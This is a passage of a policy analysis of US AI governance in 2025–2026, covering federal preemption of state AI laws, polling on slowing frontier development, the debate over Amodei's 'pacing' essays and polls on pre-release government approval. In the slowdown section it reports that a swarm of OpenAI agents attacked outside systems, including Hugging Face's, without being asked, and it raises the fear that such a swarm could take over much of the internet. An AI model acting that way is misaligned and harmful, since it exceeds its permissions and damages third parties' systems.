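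Opponents reply that Congress has nothing to replace state laws with. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argue that it makes no sense to stop the states from regulating, because they are the only part of government evidently able to protect consumers from AI companies. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, opposes both temporary and permanent moratoriums.

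Opponents of preemption also argue that states are where legislators find out what works, and the June 2026 draft is decent evidence for this. Transformer notes that its transparency rules resemble California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that its audit rules go further than a law Illinois had recently passed. If the ten-year moratorium had become law in 2025, Obernolte and Trahan would have had much less to copy. Legislators can also learn from states what to drop. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter one based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC regretted the loss of safety and testing requirements, but whether or not the change was an improvement, the experiment was limited to one state.

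Pairing preemption with federal rules divides people who agree on almost everything else. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judges it worse than nothing as written because it preempts so much state law. Policy writer Anton Leicht, as summarised by Transformer, thought the trade worthwhile because it would start building the federal machinery needed to govern AI. Transformer itself pointed out that the draft could displace some child-safety laws without an adequate federal replacement, and that states could no longer tighten frontier safety rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

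The disagreement between Bullock and Leicht depends partly on what Congress would otherwise do. If Congress is likely to pass a good law within a year or two, giving up state authority for a flawed one is a bad trade. If Congress would otherwise do nothing while AI advances quickly, three years without state rules on development may be worth accepting in exchange for audits. A specialist's support for a paired bill can therefore depend on how likely they think a better bill is, and a survey that asked only "do you support this?" would not separate that forecast from their opinion of the bill itself.

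### The attempts

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation to the Republicans' budget reconciliation bill. Senate rules require reconciliation provisions to affect spending or revenue, which a ban on state laws does not obviously do, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband grants. A state that kept its AI laws would lose the money.

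This left it unclear how much a state would be risking, according to the Center for American Progress, which says the wording probably covered the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme. After further revisions, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a five-year compromise, then turned against it. She argued that until Congress passed laws on children's safety and online privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium.

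Not all of the 99 senators opposed preemption, although people often cite the vote as though they did. Cruz, who supported it, was one of the 99. Once the compromise had collapsed, a senator who liked the idea had no reason to go on record for a losing and unpopular provision. The vote shows that this text had no chance of passing, but it is weak evidence of how many senators would accept a different one.

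By November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to which they could attach preemption. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" instead of "50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating preemption language again, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in adding it to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a bloc of left-wing House Democrats, surveyed its members and announced that a supermajority opposed adding it. Congress passed the defence bill without the preemption language.

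Trump then acted alone in an executive order of 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, as EPIC's president, Alan Butler, pointed out within days. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* concluded that only a statute with an express preemption clause would settle the matter durably.

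Agencies were slow to carry out the order. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 24 April that agencies had not completed or announced three steps due on 11 March. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are preempted by implication where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have sped up the rewrite, in which case the administration got some of what it wanted without a vote in Congress.

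In a framework published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Obernolte–Trahan draft of 4 June ran to 269 pages and went well beyond that, including compulsory audits by government-licensed firms. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, some senior Republicans thought the preemption too narrow, and several AI safety groups came out against the bill. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to parts of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

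The sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with three Republicans and three Democrats on the bill (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under the new approach, states lose authority only over the functions that the federal act itself takes on (Office of Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Some advocacy groups welcomed the change. The bill then faced the usual difficulty of getting floor time. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

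Proposals on preemption changed again after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. One was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte was still discussing with her but had not formally joined.

### What forecasters expected

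Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) is a market on whether this Congress will pass a preemption law before it ends. A second Manifold market (2025) is on a much more drastic outcome, a federal moratorium that blocks nearly all state AI rules at some point before 2030. After the midterms, the journalist Hashim (2026) made a prediction without a number in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*.

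| Date | What was happening | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republicans seek a place in the defence bill | 38% for any preemption law by 3 January 2027 (Manifold, 6 traders) |
| December 2025 | Trump signs the executive order | 34% for a near-total moratorium before 2030 (Manifold, 5 traders) |
| March 2026 | White House publishes its framework | 24% for any preemption law by 3 January 2027 (Manifold, 13 traders) |
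| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft | The draft will probably go nowhere (Transformer) |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers | A stronger bill with narrower preemption passes in early 2027 (Hashim) |

The market figures are nearly worthless as measures of informed opinion because so little was traded. When the price stood at 38%, six people had traded a total of 725 mana, less than the 1,000 that Manifold gives each new user. By March the total was about 2,300 mana, so one new user could still have moved the price a long way. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), on the original moratorium, attracted far more trading, with 61 people trading about 120,000 mana.

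Even in a heavily traded market, 38% would overstate the chance that Congress would ban state AI laws, because the question also resolves "yes" if Congress preempts only some kinds of AI regulation or merely penalises states that regulate. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would therefore have counted. An executive order would not, nor would a federal law that overrides conflicting state rules without saying so.

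Most of the fall from 38% to 24% could be due to Congress having less time left to act, so it doesn't show that traders lost faith in preemption. Congress had about thirteen and a half months left in mid-November 2025 and about nine and a half in mid-March. If the chance of passage were spread evenly over the remaining time, a forecast of 38% would shrink to about 28% by March without any news. The other four points would reflect everything traders learned over the winter, including the failure of the defence-bill attempt.

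Transformer's doubts about the June draft have held up so far. Hashim's November prediction can't be checked until the spring, but the part about preemption already looks cautious, because the leading bills as of December would leave every stronger state law in force.

### Why it kept returning and has not passed

Preemption has a few powerful backers who care about it a lot, including the president and much of the AI industry, and tens of millions of mild opponents who mostly vote on other issues. Congressional leaders can keep trying because they lose very little if they add a paragraph to a must-pass bill and have to remove it three weeks later. States also keep legislating on AI, so the complaint about a patchwork of state laws gets stronger each year that Congress does nothing about it.

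By 2026 preemption had also become a bargaining chip. Supporters of audits and federal standards needed Republican votes, and Republicans and companies wanted relief from state laws in exchange. That is why the June draft included preemption, though it was otherwise the kind of bill safety advocates had been asking for. Preemption would probably have returned in some form however badly it polled.

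Public opposition helped defeat the bare moratorium, since Blackburn's objection was close to what most voters told pollsters. It explains less about why the June draft stalled, since that draft offered roughly what half of voters seemed prepared to accept. The draft stalled because supporters of preemption want different things. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who favours some preemption, said in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous for public* (2026) that even those who agree on the principle don't agree on the level. A bill with enough preemption to satisfy Republican leaders loses the Democrats needed for 60 votes in the Senate, while industry has little reason to lobby for one narrow enough to keep them. Some Republicans don't want preemption at all. Byron Donalds, then the front-runner for his party's nomination for governor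 of Florida, broke with Trump on the issue in June. Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argued that month that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise, and that even this might not be enough.

Opponents of preemption only have to win at one veto point. If Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force, so a Democrat who expected to be in the majority by January 2027 had good reason to wait. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, judged that the election had upended Republican plans for preemption. Bills still pending in this Congress expire in early January, and the next Congress will start from text that protects stronger state laws. This approach, called floor preemption, would leave in place the 50 state regimes Trump set out to abolish, and he would have to sign the bill unless Congress overrode his veto.

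## Slowing or pausing frontier AI development

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed that the industry should slow down. President Trump and the Speaker of the House rejected the idea within a day. By contrast, congressional leaders kept trying to pass preemption even though it polls badly.

People can hold any of four opinions about slowing AI development: that AI is moving too fast, that companies should slow down, that the law should impose a pause, and that nobody should build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) without good evidence that it is safe. Majority support for one doesn't establish majority support for the next. Suppose 64 of 100 people think AI is moving too fast, 48 of those 64 want companies to slow down, and 32 of those 48 want a law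 requiring a pause. Most people in each group agree with the next step, but only 32% of the original 100 support the law.

Some people may be annoyed that chatbots arrived in schools before anyone had rules for them, but have no view on how OpenAI trains its models. Others may want OpenAI to slow down but not trust the federal government to force it to, which is plausible because many adults doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively.

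A person who is happy with the current pace of AI can still support a ban on superintelligence, because nobody uses superintelligence yet and a ban would take nothing away from anyone today. Such a ban therefore doesn't fit neatly at the end of this chain.

### The five national polls of 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55% to 77% of respondents said AI is moving too fast or should slow down. It describes the respondents as American adults, but two of the polls sampled registered voters.

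| Poll (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Pace of the "use" of AI in the US | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US AI companies should do about the speed of development | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
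| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What US AI companies should do about "powerful AI systems" | Stop until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down until then 47%, keep the current pace 14%, move faster 5% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the US | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

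The five polls, whose results range from 55% to 77%, asked two kinds of question. Fox, AP-NORC and The Economist asked respondents to judge the pace of AI development, and got 59% to 71%. CBS and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, and got the lowest and highest figures. None of the five asked whether the government should force companies to slow down, so a respondent who agrees with the Speaker that companies should restrain themselves could be in the majority in all five.

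The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were taken about a week apart, and the 22-point gap between them far exceeds the margin of error for the difference, which is about four points. The wording probably explains most of the gap. Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to both of its restrictive options, which makes keeping the current pace sound like skipping the safety check. CBS gave no reason to slow down and no end date. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes Americans as wanting to slow development but not stop it. That fits the CBS poll, in which 12% chose "stop", better than it fits Quinnipiac's, in which the comparable figure was 30%.

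AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, has the best sample of the five for measuring opinion on the pace of AI development, because it recruited a large number of adults at random. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast", and that almost everyone gave an opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a similar share, 63%, from February. However, Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose, and only 19% said the pace was about right. People without a firm view may therefore choose "about right" when they have to pick a side.

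About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the main reason politicians give for refusing a slowdown.

Both Republicans and Democrats were less likely to want AI companies to slow down or stop than to say AI was moving too fast. Majorities of Republicans said AI was moving too fast in the Fox (54%), AP-NORC (54%) and Economist (59%) polls, but only 41% wanted companies to slow down or stop in the CBS poll. Among Democrats, 82% said AI was moving too fast in the Economist poll, and 68% wanted companies to slow down or stop in the CBS poll. YouGov conducted both of those polls about two weeks apart, but one sampled adults and the other voters, so the differences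 are approximate, though large in both parties. Quinnipiac published no party breakdown, so it is unclear whether a majority of Republicans would support a slowdown under its wording.

### Polls on a pause and on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, sponsored the survey and so had a stake in the results. Respondents read short descriptions of terms such as "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI" and answered questions about both benefits and risks.

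Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, 57% said the same, with 17% saying never and 40% wanting a halt until there was proof. Support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe was also 64%, and 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

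Explaining the terms was sensible, since many people would otherwise have guessed at what "superhuman AI" meant, but it means the survey measured what people think after reading the institute's descriptions. The word "proven" is a bigger problem. No agreed test exists for proving that an AI system is safe, so a respondent who imagined six months of checks could choose the same answer as one who imagined a permanent ban.

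Other pollsters have found about the same level of support for a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in summer 2025 favoured a temporary halt, until regulation is stronger, to work on AI that could beat people at most tasks, while 16% opposed it. The question began by saying that some experts had proposed the idea, but didn't mention that others reject it.

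Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported it in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Of these results, this one comes closest to measuring support for an actual law, but the bill combines two measures, so respondents who wanted the ban but not the pause had to decide which mattered more.

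In polls that offer only a pause or nothing, 67% of Americans support a pause, but only 12% told CBS that companies should stop, because CBS also let respondents choose a slowdown. Most people who would prefer a slowdown choose a pause when the only alternative is nothing. The 67% therefore roughly measures how many people would accept a pause, including those for whom it isn't the first choice. That figure is more relevant than the 12% for predicting reactions to a bill, because legislators also vote yes or no. However, respondents had not heard months of advertising about China and lost medical cures, so support could be lower during a campaign over an actual bill.

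*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI and support for banning it on separate scales. For each scale, respondents rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7. The slowing scale includes both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose", and the researchers reversed the scores for the second before averaging. Some people agree with almost any statement, and a single agree-or-disagree question would count all of them as supporters. Using both wordings partly cancels out this habit.

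### What AI researchers want

AI researchers were much less keen on slowing down than the public, at least in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey of 2,778 published researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question was about which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future:

| Preferred pace | Share of researchers |
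|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Most researchers did not want AI progress to slow down, even though the question told them to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", which removes the worry that a rival country would pull ahead. About 35% preferred slower progress and 38% faster. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so many who wanted more safety work evidently saw no need to slow AI progress for it.

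Only 15% of invited researchers took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If he is right that the survey leaned towards alarm, the true share of researchers who wanted slower progress in 2023 was probably below 35%.

These figures are dated, since the researchers answered before AI systems could do much research of their own. The evidence from 2025 is limited. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey of AI researchers in which four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. Opposing the fastest possible pace does not necessarily mean wanting a slower pace than today's. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build artificial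 general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon", while the other groups showed little agreement, either internally or with each other. But only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and the response rate was 10%.

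By November 2026, opinion among AI researchers seems to have moved. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Compared with 35% in 2023, this looks like a big shift, and the events of 2026 make one believable. Its size is uncertain because the surveys asked different questions, one about frontier development and the other about global AI progress, and surveys with different invitation lists can differ by many points even if nobody has changed their mind.

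Experts who agree that AI poses serious risks still disagree about what to do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the interviewees disagreed about how to govern it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the best ways to address them, and predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority.

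A majority of national security specialists surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI catastrophe "at or above" what they would tolerate in pursuit of AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute also supported this survey. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because the majority may include respondents who put the risk exactly at their limit and so still tolerate it. It also doesn't amount to support for a slowdown.

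### Why open letters don't measure opinion

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that the concern exists inside the companies, but it doesn't show how common it is, because employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or worried that signing would hurt their chances of promotion. A random poll of 1,300 employees would be more informative because it would also count those who disagreed.

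A signature is also weak evidence of which policy the signer wants, because statements often need vague wording to attract many signers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". IFP, a think tank that studies innovation policy, called the term "pacing" vague and compatible with many different measures.

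*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signers included researchers, public figures and members of the public, so the total doesn't show how many experts support a ban. Concern about extinction from AI also doesn't always mean support for a pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed a 2023 statement that ranked this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but he thought the pause that others proposed that year made little sense.

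### The arguments over a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) explains why he changed his mind about the pace of AI development, though not about a pause. He writes that in 2023 it was unclear what anyone would do with extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous ones. He writes that current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

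Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second is that in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

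In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation), Castro replies that there is no empirical basis for estimating the chance of extinction, since it depends on a long chain of events that nobody has seen in full. He adds that better AI would give researchers better tools for finding vulnerabilities and testing safeguards, so slowing AI development would also slow that safety work.

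Amodei's account of 2023 partly supports this. If a pause then would have postponed the models that made safety research worthwhile, someone in 2028 might say the same about a pause now. The disagreement is about whether what researchers learn from the next model will outweigh the danger it poses to everyone else, and Castro's point about missing evidence applies to both answers. Researchers would also still have their existing models during a slowdown.

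A slowdown could also delay medical treatments and economic growth. IFP takes these delays seriously but thinks a well-designed slowdown could avoid much of them. The government would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research, and a company that crossed one would have reasons to move staff and computing power into safety work or useful applications of existing models. Progress could still be much faster than today. This plan would need a regulator that can set the thresholds well. IFP's first recommendations are for basic transparency and more money for the government's AI testing centre, which suggests that such a regulator doesn't exist yet.

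The most important objection in Washington is that if only American companies slow down, Chinese ones will catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, endorses Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei lists export controls among those ways.

But a lead of months gives the United States only months to be cautious. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations fail, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it can without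 losing its lead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to stop racing. Suppose a government sees an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, for an expected gain of 50. If it also sees a 10% chance that the race ends in a disaster with a loss of 1,000, its expected loss of 100 outweighs that gain, and it should prefer that everyone stop. The paper cites the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the network of national safety institutes that followed, as signs that governments are starting to worry in this way. However, those steps required far less sacrifice from the signatories than giving up a lead in AI would.

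Each side would also have to believe that the other had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models what happens to such an agreement as computing power keeps growing. In its baseline case, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins, but less than six months after everyone has complied for two years. Inspectors therefore have less and less time to detect cheating. If only the leading country paused, its pause could last at most 12 months before the trailing country overtook it.

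In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if countries race, 29% if the leading country pauses alone and does safety work, and 6.7% if both sides pause for two years. These figures depend on the risk estimates fed into the model, so they are not evidence that racing is 80% likely to end in catastrophe. The benefit of a pause also depends heavily on the assumed speed of AI development. If AI takes twice as long to reach its full capabilities, the figure for the two-year mutual pause rises to 26%.

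Supporters admit that enforcement would have drawbacks. The 2025 proposal for an agreement on superintelligence acknowledges that such an agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and hurt financial markets. IFP recommends developing verification technology now, including a data centre built so outsiders can check what it runs, whether or not governments ever agree to slow down.

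### The dispute of autumn 2026

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing development did not mean halting it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed, and soon the four largest AI companies had endorsed slowing down.

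House Speaker Mike Johnson responded on television the next day. Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* that he said Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", warned about losing ground to China and pointed out that the companies can halt their work whenever they like. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution", but that the companies had no consensus on what the rules should be. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had already told the companies to slow down on their own.

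Trump was blunter, blaming the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and saying he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Kevin Hassett, another Trump adviser, said the administration was studying a kill switch but wanted the private sector to run any slowdown (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Even Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, who called for a much bigger federal role, ruled out a moratorium.

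Any company can stop on its own, as Johnson said, but it would fall behind the others. If they all agree to slow down, they may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Amodei had said that, for this reason, some kinds of coordination would need government support. Saunders notes that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but the AI-related bill due for a House vote that week dealt with who pays for data centres' electricity connections.

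On 29 September, hours before AI executives met Trump at the White House, Johnson said of new guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary" (Stan, 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, reached that day, is a set of voluntary commitments.

Anthropic then chose on its own to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

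Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both men could be right, since Anthropic may lose a lot of business if a model is late while its researchers carry on with nearly everything else. Lifland expects that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

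Anthropic can end either measure whenever it likes, and neither binds OpenAI or Google, whereas a law would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. But he describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". The best-known corporate advocate of a slowdown therefore opposes the pause that two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters they would accept. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills before Congress in December, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

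### The chances of a mandated slowdown

Lifland estimates the effect a rule would have, not the likelihood that Congress will pass one. The LEAP panel's even odds of a restricted release by 2030 don't measure that likelihood either. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged in September that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. This forecast has no number or date, but it is a useful basis for building one that does.

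The LEAP panel's answers imply roughly a 16% chance of a major AI disaster by 2031. If Congress had a 50% chance of mandating a slowdown after such a disaster and a 5% chance without one, the overall chance would be 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.05, or about 12%. The 50% and 5% are illustrative. Someone who thinks the Democratic victory in November made a law much more likely without a disaster could raise the 5% to 20%, which would make the overall chance about 25%. Trump could still veto such a law until January 2029.

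Forecasts of a mandated slowdown also depend on what counts as one. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A forecaster who counts that as a mandated slowdown should give a much higher probability than one who counts only an order from Congress that companies stop training.

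## Government approval before powerful models are released

Instead of limiting the pace of the whole industry, a government can check powerful models one at a time before companies release them. Polls find majorities for nearly every version of this idea, and three bills under discussion in Congress in December 2026 would each enact some of it. The versions differ in how much they leave to the company, and they form a ladder with four rungs:

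1. Voluntary testing: the government offers to test a model, and the developer can decline.
2. Mandatory testing: the developer must test the model, or let somebody else test it, and report the results. It can then release the model whatever the results were.
3. Mandatory standards: the model must meet safety requirements, and a developer that releases one that fails them has broken the law.
4. Approval: the developer can't release the model until an official says yes. This is an authorisation regime.

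Suppose a new model can give usable help with making a biological weapon. Under voluntary testing, the government finds this out only if the developer agreed to the test. Under mandatory testing, the government finds out regardless, but the developer can still legally release the model. Under mandatory standards, releasing it would be illegal, and the government could fine the developer afterwards. Under an approval requirement, the developer can't release the model until an official approves it.

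Some bills add a power to block a release, which is easy to confuse with an approval requirement because officials can stop a dangerous model under either. But if officials do nothing, the model can be released unless approval is required. An agency with too few testers would therefore let most models through if it had only a blocking power, and delay most of them if they needed its approval.

### What the polls asked

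In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people to choose between approaches to regulating advanced AI. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% chose requiring companies to adopt safety measures and security standards and to get approval from a government board before deployment. Seven percent preferred no regulation of developers, and 20% were unsure. Support was 74% in both parties.

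Respondents could choose either a package of standards and approval or nothing. Someone who wanted the standards but thought the board a waste of money would still have picked the package, so the 73% doesn't measure support for approval alone.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters distinguishes more clearly between support for different levels of oversight. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and most of the poll's questions were forced choices between two policies. The table adds a ninth question, which offered a choice between standards and a ban.

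| Choice or proposal | Nearest rung | In favour | Opposed, or chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required review, over voluntary review | Mandatory testing | 65% | 22% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | Mandatory testing | 71% | 13% |
| Federal national-security testing | Testing, voluntary or mandatory | 59% | 23% |
| Mandatory standards, over no regulation | Mandatory standards | 78% | 8% |
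| Mandatory standards, over a ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 66% | 21% |
| Government-led standards, over company-led ones | Mandatory standards | 62% | 24% |
| A formal review process before release | Testing or approval | 65% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, over a light touch | Approval | 68% | 20% |
| A focus on safety review, over AI's opportunities | None in particular | 69% | 19% |

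Support hardly falls as the rules get stricter. Mandatory testing got 71%, and a review like the one for new drugs got 68%. Perhaps most people who want tests also want an official to be able to refuse approval. Or perhaps they hear "safety" and "review" and agree, without thinking much about who makes the final decision. The poll can't show which explanation is right, because respondents weren't asked to choose between government approval and mandatory standards without approval, which is the choice Congress faces between some of its current bills.

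The question asking voters to choose between required and voluntary review is the most useful, because the two options are one step apart in strictness and President Trump had chosen voluntary review about a week earlier. Voters preferred required review by nearly three to one, though only 50% of those under 35 did.

The 78% is the highest figure partly because the alternative, no regulation, is so unpopular. Even a ban on AI more powerful than today's was preferred to it, by 63% to 17%. A similar question in January 2025 gave 48% to 18%, but some of the 15-point rise could be because the 2026 ban was explicitly temporary, lasting until research proves such systems safe, and the 2026 sample consisted of likely voters. Support for standards over no regulation rose by only five points between the two polls, which is about the margin of error for the comparison if the first poll was as precise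 as the second. The standards question included an approval board only in the first poll, so the board seems to have had little effect on support.

Support was even higher for three further statements, which respondents were asked to agree or disagree with, a format that makes almost any proposal look more popular. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should make sure somebody deals with the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The last statement resembles an approval requirement but doesn't specify to whom companies would have to demonstrate control.

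### How far to trust the June poll

The poll of 1,007 people has a published margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1, so after weighting the poll is about as precise as a random sample of 545. Its respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join, and the margin doesn't account for this self-selection.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Among Democrats, 82% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, as did 77% of Republicans, and 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans favored a formal review before release. Democrats were more supportive of government-led standards (67% to 61%) and Republicans of national-security testing (65% to 56%), as one would expect from the wording. But the poll had only about 339 Republicans, so each Republican figure has a margin of error of roughly seven points,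 and even the nine-point gap on national-security testing could be chance. The poll does show that Republican voters don't reject oversight. The institute overstates this in a chart title claiming that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, although its own figure for government-led standards is 61%.

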